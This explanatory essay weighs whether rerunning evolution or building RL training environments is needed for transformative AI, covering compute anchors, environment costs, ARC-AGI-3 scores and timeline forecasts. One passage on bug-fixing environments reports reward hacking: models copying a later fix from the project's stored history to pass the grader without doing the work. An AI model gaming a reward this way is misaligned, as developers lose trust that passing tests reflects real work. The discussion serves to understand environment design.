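A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because an observer soon learns that the picture is only noise and has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels at random, it fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

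Hughes and colleagues argued that a language model trained on a fixed dataset must also eventually stop producing anything new to an observer, because the observer could learn the same patterns the model learned from its data. They judged that simulated worlds have a similar limit. AdA would stop surprising a human observer after about a month of training, because its tasks and its network were both too limited. POET would stop once its robots could cross every kind of terrain the program can describe.

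The paper itself contains much of the reply. Developers keep retraining models on new data, including some from conversations with users, so the dataset isn't really fixed. A model can also combine ideas in new ways while working on a problem, if something outside it checks the results. And a person reading Wikipedia in a sensible order would keep finding it both new and learnable until they reached the limits of their memory. The argument therefore strictly applies only to an observer who can master the whole dataset, which no human can do. It also concerns superhuman intelligence, so a system could do most of what people can do even if it eventually stopped surprising some very patient observer.

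### Rewards for fixing a bug

Developers have nevertheless acted on the objection by adding a stage of reinforcement learning after training on text. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter published by Epoch AI, and described what an RL environment for a language model contains. One of their examples is a task in which the model has to repair a piece of software. It works roughly like this:

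1. The developer copies a software project as it stood just before a programmer fixed a known bug, and puts the copy on an isolated system.
2. A written prompt tells the model what is wrong and asks it to fix the problem.
3. The model reads files, edits them and runs the code. It sees the result of each command before choosing the next.
4. An automatic grader runs the project's tests. Tests that failed because of the bug should now pass, and tests that passed before should still pass.
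5. The model makes many separate attempts, and training makes the choices in the successful ones more likely.

This environment responds to what the model does, unlike a stored text. A bad edit produces an error message, and the model can try again.

The fifth step works only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Suppose the model succeeds in four of 64 attempts, and each success scores 1 and each failure 0. The average is 0.06, so each success is 0.94 above it and each failure 0.06 below. Training uses these differences to determine which attempts to encourage. If all 64 get the same score, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. POET and XLand filtered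 their tasks on much the same principle.

The people interviewed worried most about models that get the reward without doing the work. In the bug-fixing task, a model can search the project's stored history for the later version in which the programmer fixed the bug, then copy the fix. Adding tools and files to make an environment more realistic also adds more places for such loopholes, and one founder said that removing them takes many rounds of checking.

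Other environments imitate Airbnb, a Bloomberg terminal or Excel, with tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. A lab researcher complained that many of these imitations are too buggy to be useful. One founder found mathematics problems easy to produce but thought practice on them carried over less well to other abilities. This is probably one reason developers want many kinds of environment.

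### Who builds them and what they cost

Dozens of small companies now specialise in RL environments. Older firms such as Surge and Mercor, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data, sell them too. AI developers also build their own, partly to keep their plans secret, and some work with the companies whose software they want their models to use.

The known prices come from interviews and trade reports. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, estimated that an ordinary website copy costs about $20,000. Most of the other figures come from Barber and Denain.

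| What the developer pays for | Reported price |
|---|---|
| A copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Sole use of an environment or task | Four to five times the normal price |
| Computation to train on one task | About $2,400 |

The last figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. Mechanize expected that one attempt at a task would soon use about 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At $15 per million tokens, an attempt costs $7.50, so 64 attempts in one training run cost $480, and using the task in five runs costs $2,400. Mechanize concluded that developers who buy cheap, poor tasks will waste expensive computation on them. Mechanize sells environments, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. The total also depends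 heavily on the price per token. If an attempt costs the developer $1, the total is $320.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the environments in use. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites for its ChatGPT Agent, and that developers reuse them for later models. Spending gives a rough idea of the possible scale. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments over the next year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks if all of it were spent on them. AdA had a pool of 25 billion tasks, although they were far more alike.

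A billion dollars is still small compared with OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development, which Barber and Denain put at roughly $19 billion.

These environments let us check Cotra's assumption that running the agent takes far more computation than running its world. A model that uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 10¹⁷ FLOP for an attempt of 500,000 tokens. A computer able to run Minecraft would do about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 2% as much, if it ran the software project at full speed for an hour. Her assumption holds in this case, but it fails when a second language model grades the attempt, because a grader of the same size that reads the whole attempt needs about as much computation as the agent did.

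Time can be a bigger obstacle than computation. A reader of a Redwood Research post asked whether an AI meant to replace a month of human work needs a training environment that lasts a month, which would be extremely expensive. Often it doesn't, because a model can write in an hour what takes a programmer days. But if the work involves waiting for a customer to reply or a crop to grow, the developer needs a good enough simulation of the customer or crop that runs faster than real time.

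### Getting computers to build the tasks

Hand-built tasks may not be enough. Mechanize claimed in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that models will generalise broadly from RL only after practising on tasks equivalent to tens of thousands of years of work. At 250 working days a year, 10,000 years of work is 2.5 million day-long tasks, which would cost $500 million to $5 billion at $200 to $2,000 each. The estimate of how much practice is needed again comes from a vendor of such tasks, which has a financial interest in a high number.

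Mechanize proposed producing tasks faster by having models reproduce existing software exactly. The original program defines the right behaviour, so nobody has to invent a goal. Mechanize admitted that writing thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly.

Language models can do some of this work, as they did in AutoEnv and Absolute Zero. A summary of *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* describes an AI agent that rewrites slow environments in faster code for less than $10 each, with one running 22,320 times faster afterwards. This speeds up environments that somebody has already designed, but it doesn't make them richer.

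### Games without instructions

Training on human data and human-built tasks might produce systems that can handle only what people have already written about. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, tests for this limit. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. They contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and draw only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and things that move with a purpose.

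These worlds take very little computation. The designers began with Unity, a standard game engine, but found it too slow to work with and wrote a simpler one that produces at least 1,000 frames a second. Thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Few simulated worlds in earlier experiments had such a definite standard for variety.

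Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. An AI's score on each level is the human baseline number of moves divided by the AI's number of moves, squared. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

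When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the paper's April figures. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, later reported that Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In that setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level with about 26% more moves than the human baseline would get the same score, so 62.7% isn't the share of levels Astra solved.

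Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that news reports, including its own, had compared this with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard setup. Some of the difference came from the setup, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping the reasoning, and condensing it when it grew too long, tripled Sol's score. The fairest comparison over time is therefore from 0.50% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for six months. But human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so 99.9% may be the fairer score to compare with theirs.

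With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. But the run cost about $315 per game, compared with about $13 to have a person try one.

These results count against the foundation's claim, made in the paper that introduced the test, that a language model's reasoning depends on how much it knows about the field. The test's designers had tried to make the games unlike anything in a model's training data, but they worried that a developer could train a model on large numbers of similar games. They suspected this had happened with their earlier tests, after one of Google's models used the tests' private colour code without being told about it. To make this harder, they kept most of the new games secret and made them different from the published ones. ARC Prize called Astra's result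 meaningful progress towards generalisation, but did not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. The games also contain no opponent that learns.

### Starting from nothing

Developers reached broad ability without a simulated planet or an evolving population, and with a tiny fraction of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor. This is strong evidence against the view that rerunning evolution was the only way to get there. It is much weaker evidence about whether a simulation could have produced intelligence without human data. An untrained network given the bug-fixing task, for example, would press keys at random. With about 100 characters to choose from, it would type a particular ten-character command about once in 10²⁰ tries, and fixing the bug takes many correct commands. All 64 attempts would fail, as would a billion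 more, so the network would never get a reward to learn from. RL environments of this kind can improve only a model that can already do the task occasionally, and language models got that far by learning from people.

This history partly supports both Christiano and Ngo. The software worlds that developers built take little computation to run, as Christiano would have expected. But Ngo asked in 2020 whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had far more computing power. Developers first used what people had already written, then paid people hundreds or thousands of dollars for each new task. Designing good environments was difficult, and developers managed it by using human knowledge that a simulation of evolution would not have. DeepMind's AlphaZero began with random numbers and no human examples, and it discovered new strategies in chess and Go, but it learned only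 to play board games.

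## What each view implies for time and cost

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its language model Grok 4 in 2025, one of the largest published figures for any model, though newer models have probably used more. Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP is a little over 14 orders of magnitude higher. According to *The singularity* (2025), a training run like that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 takes about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 100 days. At that speed, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 10¹⁴ years, or ten thousand times the age of the universe.

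Forecasters who use the anchor therefore assume that computing will keep getting cheaper and budgets larger, and estimate when somebody could afford the run. The effect of the dispute about simulated worlds on that date depends on how fast computing grows.

### From FLOP to years

The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, a rate that *The singularity* takes from Epoch AI. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. Some of the growth comes from better chips, but most comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

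If budgets stayed fixed, developers could use more computing only as its price fell. Epoch AI reports that Cotra assumed the price halves every 2.5 years, so a tenfold increase in computing would take 8.3 years. The true rate is uncertain, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) put the recent halving time at three to four years. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn also expected slow progress in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He later changed his mind because AI chips now do much of their arithmetic at lower precision, and their performance at that precision has improved faster than Moore's law (the rule that chips double in capacity about every two years).

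The table applies both rates to three of the totals calculated earlier, counting from Grok 4 in 2025.

| What the simulation includes | Total FLOP | Years at fivefold growth | Years with cheaper hardware only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains, with an environment that costs almost nothing | 10⁴¹ | 20 | 119 |
| Brains and a detailed world for every worm | 10⁴⁸ | 30 | 177 |
| Every atom, at 1 FLOP/s each | 10⁶⁰ | 48 | 277 |

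If Christiano is right, the total is 10⁴¹ or less. Shah never gave a figure. Simulating detailed worlds for the worms would add 10 years at the fast rate and 58 years at the slow rate.

Ngo's worry is harder to convert into years. If developers had to run a full evolution in each of a thousand worlds to find one that rewards general intelligence, the computation needed would grow by three orders of magnitude, adding 4 years at the fast rate or 25 at the slow one. But if nobody knew how to design even one promising world, waiting for more computation would not help.

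### Money and energy

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the price of computation has halved every 2.5 years since then, a dollar now buys about 5 × 10¹⁷. If we round that up to 10¹⁸, the computation for Grok 4 cost about $500 million, and 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost $10²³. That is nearly a billion years of world economic output, at a little over $100 trillion a year. Detailed worlds for the worms would raise the cost to $10³⁰.

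Computation can't keep growing fivefold a year for long enough to reach Cotra's figure. If it grew at that rate while its price fell by about a quarter a year, the cost of the largest run would rise nearly fourfold a year. Starting from $500 million in 2025, a single run would cost as much as the world's annual economic output by about 2034. That run would use roughly 10³³ FLOP, still eight orders of magnitude short of Cotra's figure.

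Energy is another limit. At the 10⁻¹¹ joules per FLOP of recent graphics chips, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10³⁰ joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in 250,000 years. Chips that reached the theoretical minimum of about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per FLOP could do the same computation with less than 20 years of humanity's present energy use. But even at that minimum, simulating every atom would take 10⁴¹ joules, as much as the Sun emits in eight million years. The table's figure of 48 years for this case comes from extending a growth rate far past the point where it could continue.

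Errors in a growth rate also compound. In a 2026 review of Cotra's report, Astral Codex Ten concluded that her largest mistake concerned algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the computation needed for a given result. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Over 20 years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 190, and 200% a year multiplies it by 3.5 billion. The difference is seven orders of magnitude, as much as simulating detailed worlds for all the worms would add to the computation. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on this trend.

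### Generations that have to wait

Even with an unlimited budget, some steps have to happen in order. An animal can't have offspring before it has grown up, and natural selection can't act on the offspring until they have lived too. Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds contain about 300 million generations if each lasts a year. If a computer simulated each generation in one minute, simulating them all would take about 600 years. Buying ten times as many computers would let the developer simulate ten times as many animals, but it wouldn't make each generation run faster.

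In a 2021 interview, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Cotra about a similar delay, in which a project might spend decades running its computation after it could afford to start. She suspected the delay would usually be much shorter. A network that needs 100 million examples can often learn well by processing 100,000 at once, in 1,000 steps. The examples don't depend on one another, so more machines shorten the job. But Cotra was unsure this would work for the evolution anchor, or for tasks where an agent has to act for a long time before learning whether it has succeeded. She thought a fuller version of her report might give more probability to late dates for this reason.

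A developer who selects more strictly and allows more mutations could need far fewer generations than nature did. But if a plan helps an animal only after a simulated winter, the computer has to simulate that winter first, no matter how many copies of the animal it runs.

### One-tenth of a forecast

The evolution anchor had only 10% of the weight in Cotra's forecast, so even a very large error in it could not change the result much. According to Epoch AI, the forecast gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If the cost of the environment ruled out the evolutionary route until then, that chance would fall by at most ten percentage points. The median, around 2050, would hardly move, because the anchor contributes very little probability before that date.

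Cotra told Filan that she had tried giving all six anchors equal weight, and had also tried using only the three based on neural networks. Neither changed the median much. Astral Codex Ten reported a similar result from keeping only the anchor based on a human brain and tasks lasting hours to days. (The same article gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹, a slip of four orders of magnitude that doesn't affect any of its conclusions.)

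Sempere therefore suggested that most readers change their forecasts only slightly. Someone who keeps a careful forecast and doesn't rely much on the evolution anchor might change it by about 0.1%. Someone who had favoured Cotra's report over other forecasts, and now moved all the weight on the anchor to much later dates, might change theirs by about 10%. Sempere also thought readers should put slightly less trust in the argument that this is the most important century in history, and slightly more in funds that save money for the distant future. People who relied mainly on the evolution anchor could, he thought, reasonably change their views by much more.

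### The anchor as a ceiling

Sempere was one of them, since he used the anchor as an upper bound. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, used it similarly. He wrote on his blog Cold Takes in 2021 that if computing grew as Cotra expected, even extreme amounts such as the evolution anchor would probably become affordable this century. This gives readers a reason to expect advanced AI by 2100 even if they doubt the cheaper routes to it.

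A rough version of Cotra's calculation shows how much depends on the size of the anchor. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold, in about 2070. She capped a project's spending at 1% of the largest economy's output. If the American economy grew by 3% a year, that cap would be about $900 billion in 2070, enough for 9 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra also expected algorithmic progress to halve the computation needed every two to three years. Twenty halvings by 2070 would reduce the requirement from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP, so the project would be just about affordable.

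Starting from 10⁴⁸ instead delays this until the 2120s, because chips will have stopped getting cheaper and progress will depend on algorithms and economic growth. That date assumes that better learning algorithms also make it cheaper to simulate the worms' surroundings, such as mud. If they don't, only economic growth would help after 2070, and the worms' worlds would become affordable about a thousand years later. An upper limit of 10⁴⁸ no longer supports the claim about this century.

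The claim depends heavily on its assumptions, even if simulating the environment takes no compute. Cotra capped how much better algorithms could reduce the compute needed, but the calculation above ignores that cap. If they could reduce it only by a factor of 100,000, the date for 10⁴¹ FLOP would move from 2070 to about 2150. When Astral Codex Ten assumed lower spending, slower economic growth and slower improvement in chips, along with faster algorithmic progress, the evolution anchor implied no human-level AI this century.

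Commenters on Sempere's post disagreed partly because they had different uses of the anchor in mind. The reader who had worked out the planetary budget defended Cotra by saying that nobody would ever get near 10⁴¹ FLOP and that the anchor barely affected her forecast. Shah objected that Sempere was addressing people who used the anchor as an upper bound, so its small weight in Cotra's forecast was irrelevant. He added that he put very little weight on it himself. The reader then conceded that a few more orders of magnitude could delay the date by decades or even centuries for anyone who extrapolates computing trends until they reach the anchor, but thought people should stop making that kind of extrapolation.

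### Evolution Lite

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who forecasts AI progress, described a version of the evolutionary route that needs less computation in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021; an OOM is an order of magnitude). He imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that projects that actually used 10²³ FLOP could have used 10³⁵, and asked what researchers would have built by the end of 2020. One of his five answers, "Crystal Nights", was to rerun evolution with a millionth of the computation in Cotra's estimate.

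His main savings were:

- starting with large-brained land animals that reproduce sexually, which he thought might save one or two orders of magnitude
- making big brains cost the animals little energy, and letting parents pass on some of what their brains had learned
- raising the mutation rate, stopping wasteful contests such as the growth of ever larger antlers, and intervening when a species got stuck
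- putting up monoliths that dispense food to animals that solve reasoning puzzles, some of which could also teach English.

One participant in the discussion asked how many chimpanzees a breeder would need to produce a species as intelligent as ours, and suggested that the plan would work if the number was below a trillion. If a chimpanzee's brain runs at a third of a human brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, simulating the brains of a trillion chimpanzees for 20 years each would take about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, which is close to Kokotajlo's compute budget.

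But Kokotajlo also wanted a planet-sized world with detailed, realistic physics, and the figure he started from, Cotra's, doesn't include one. If a million of the chimpanzees lived at a time, breeding them would take 20 million simulated years. At the rate estimated earlier, simulating the planet for that long would take 2.5 × 10³⁹ FLOP, about 12,000 times as much as simulating the brains. Simulating only a hectare around each animal would take about a third as much computation as the brains. Evolution Lite therefore fits the budget only if a small or crude world is good enough, as Christiano expects.

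The monoliths would not settle Ngo's question either. They would reward reasoning directly, which rarely happens in nature, but the animals might become very good at monolith puzzles and little else. Kokotajlo's example of dog breeding suggests that deliberate selection can be much faster than natural selection, but breeders have mostly selected for traits that wolves already had.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will reach 10³⁵ FLOP 12 years after Grok 4, compared with 20 years for the full anchor. If it grows only because hardware gets cheaper, reaching 10³⁵ FLOP will take 69 years. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, even this smaller version would cost $10¹⁷, or nearly a thousand years of world output, which is far too expensive today.

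Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that at least one of his five projects would have produced transformative AI within the five years. Cotra's forecast implied about 50% for the same amount of computation. Kokotajlo's other projects included a much larger language model and a game-playing agent trained on thousands of existing games, so his confidence did not depend on evolution. He listed evolution partly as a fallback, in case intelligence needs some special ingredient that only a blind search would find.

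### Hobbhahn's and Yudkowsky's objections

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn reduced the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% in his best version of Cotra's model, and to 5% in a personal forecast that allowed for things the model leaves out. He argued that gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern training, is much more efficient than evolution. Gradient descent calculates which way to change each adjustable number in a network to reduce the error, whereas evolution relies on random changes. He also argued that developers can build human knowledge into AI systems, which lets them skip large parts of evolution.

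The first reason applies to the search for a good brain. It doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate the world around that brain, so an agent that learns by gradient descent in a simulated forest still needs the forest. Human knowledge can also replace much of the forest, as training on text has done. Hobbhahn's best-guess median was 2036 and Cotra's was about 2052, but most of the difference probably came from his faster algorithmic progress and lower estimate of the computation an AI would need to run. By December 2023 he thought even his most aggressive version, with a median of 2032, was too cautious.

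Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay opens with Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, Moravec was nearly right about how fast computers would become but wrong about when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He made the same objection to comparing evolution with researchers who understand what they are trying to build. He expected the researchers to find a different approach that needed much less computation.

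Karnofsky replied that he would take an analysis based on power consumption seriously if power consumption tracked performance as well as computation does. He noted that AI systems had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the time they used insect-like amounts of computation, and had begun to recognise images and speech as their computation came closer to that of the human brain. Carl Shulman, co-author of *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, argued that growth in computing has driven most progress in AI, partly because it lets researchers try more ideas and makes new algorithms worthwhile. If researchers usually find a good algorithm soon after they have enough computing power for it, a biological estimate can still serve as an upper bound.

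Christiano offered some evidence from chess. A team could have matched the 1995 computer world champion with about a fiftieth of the champion's computation by using modern algorithms, or for less than a thousandth of the money by using modern hardware. But he noted that old chess programs could hardly use enough computing to match the programs of 2015, so software looks much more important in that comparison.

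The replies to Yudkowsky are fairly persuasive about algorithms, but they don't answer Sempere's objection. Researchers could have as much computing power as evolution used, and learning methods at least as good, and still lack a world to use them in. This would not have troubled Yudkowsky, who expected AI to arrive sooner and by another route. Astral Codex Ten concluded in its 2026 review that he was right to expect earlier dates, but that the gains had come from the existing approach rather than the new one he expected.

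### What forecasters rely on now

In 2022, Cotra brought her own median forecast for transformative AI forward to 2040. Her reasons included giving more weight to models that learn from short tasks and setting a lower bar for transformative AI, based on automating AI research. In 2023, Tom Davidson, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, published a revised model in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox later put newer data from Epoch AI into Davidson's model. In those data, training computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined growth of 10.7-fold. Davidson and Cotra had expected combined growth of about 3.6-fold. With the new figures, the model gives 2030. The growth rate for computation in these data is lower than the fivefold rate used above, partly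 because it includes projections for the next few years.

Ahuja and Schmidt had already written in 2023 that Cotra's report was becoming less informative, because forecasters could now extrapolate from what AI systems do. The best-known example is the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In July 2026, the forecast for the first general AI system in the forecasting site Metaculus's list of AGI questions was October 2032.

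None of these forecasts requires anyone to rerun evolution, so they don't depend on how detailed a simulated worm's environment must be. The supply of training environments could still affect them. Cotra told Filan in 2021 that data and environments might delay transformative AI even after the computation became affordable.

Her main anchors also depended on the effective horizon length of the training environment, which is roughly how long a model has to act before it gets useful feedback. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, but when starting a company, it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. Epoch AI gives her central estimate as 10³² FLOP if the feedback comes within seconds or minutes and 10³⁷ if it takes weeks to decades. These anchors had 65% of the weight in her forecast, so it depended far more on the choice of training tasks than on the compute needed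 to simulate evolution.

Tasks had already been getting longer when she made the forecast. She pointed out that agents playing Atari games in 2015 effectively looked about seven seconds ahead, while those playing StarCraft and Dota in 2020 looked five to ten minutes ahead. Developers who know which intermediate steps are useful can also shorten the wait for feedback by rewarding those steps.

Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures team, the group behind the April update, that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously accelerate its own development. If the horizon was 16 hours in the spring of 2026 and kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working month, or about 170 hours, in the middle of 2027. This assumes developers can keep finding tasks that teach models to work for that long. The past trend already reflects the difficulty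 of making environments for tasks that take minutes or hours. But if environments for month-long work are much harder to build or check, progress could slow well before computing power runs short.
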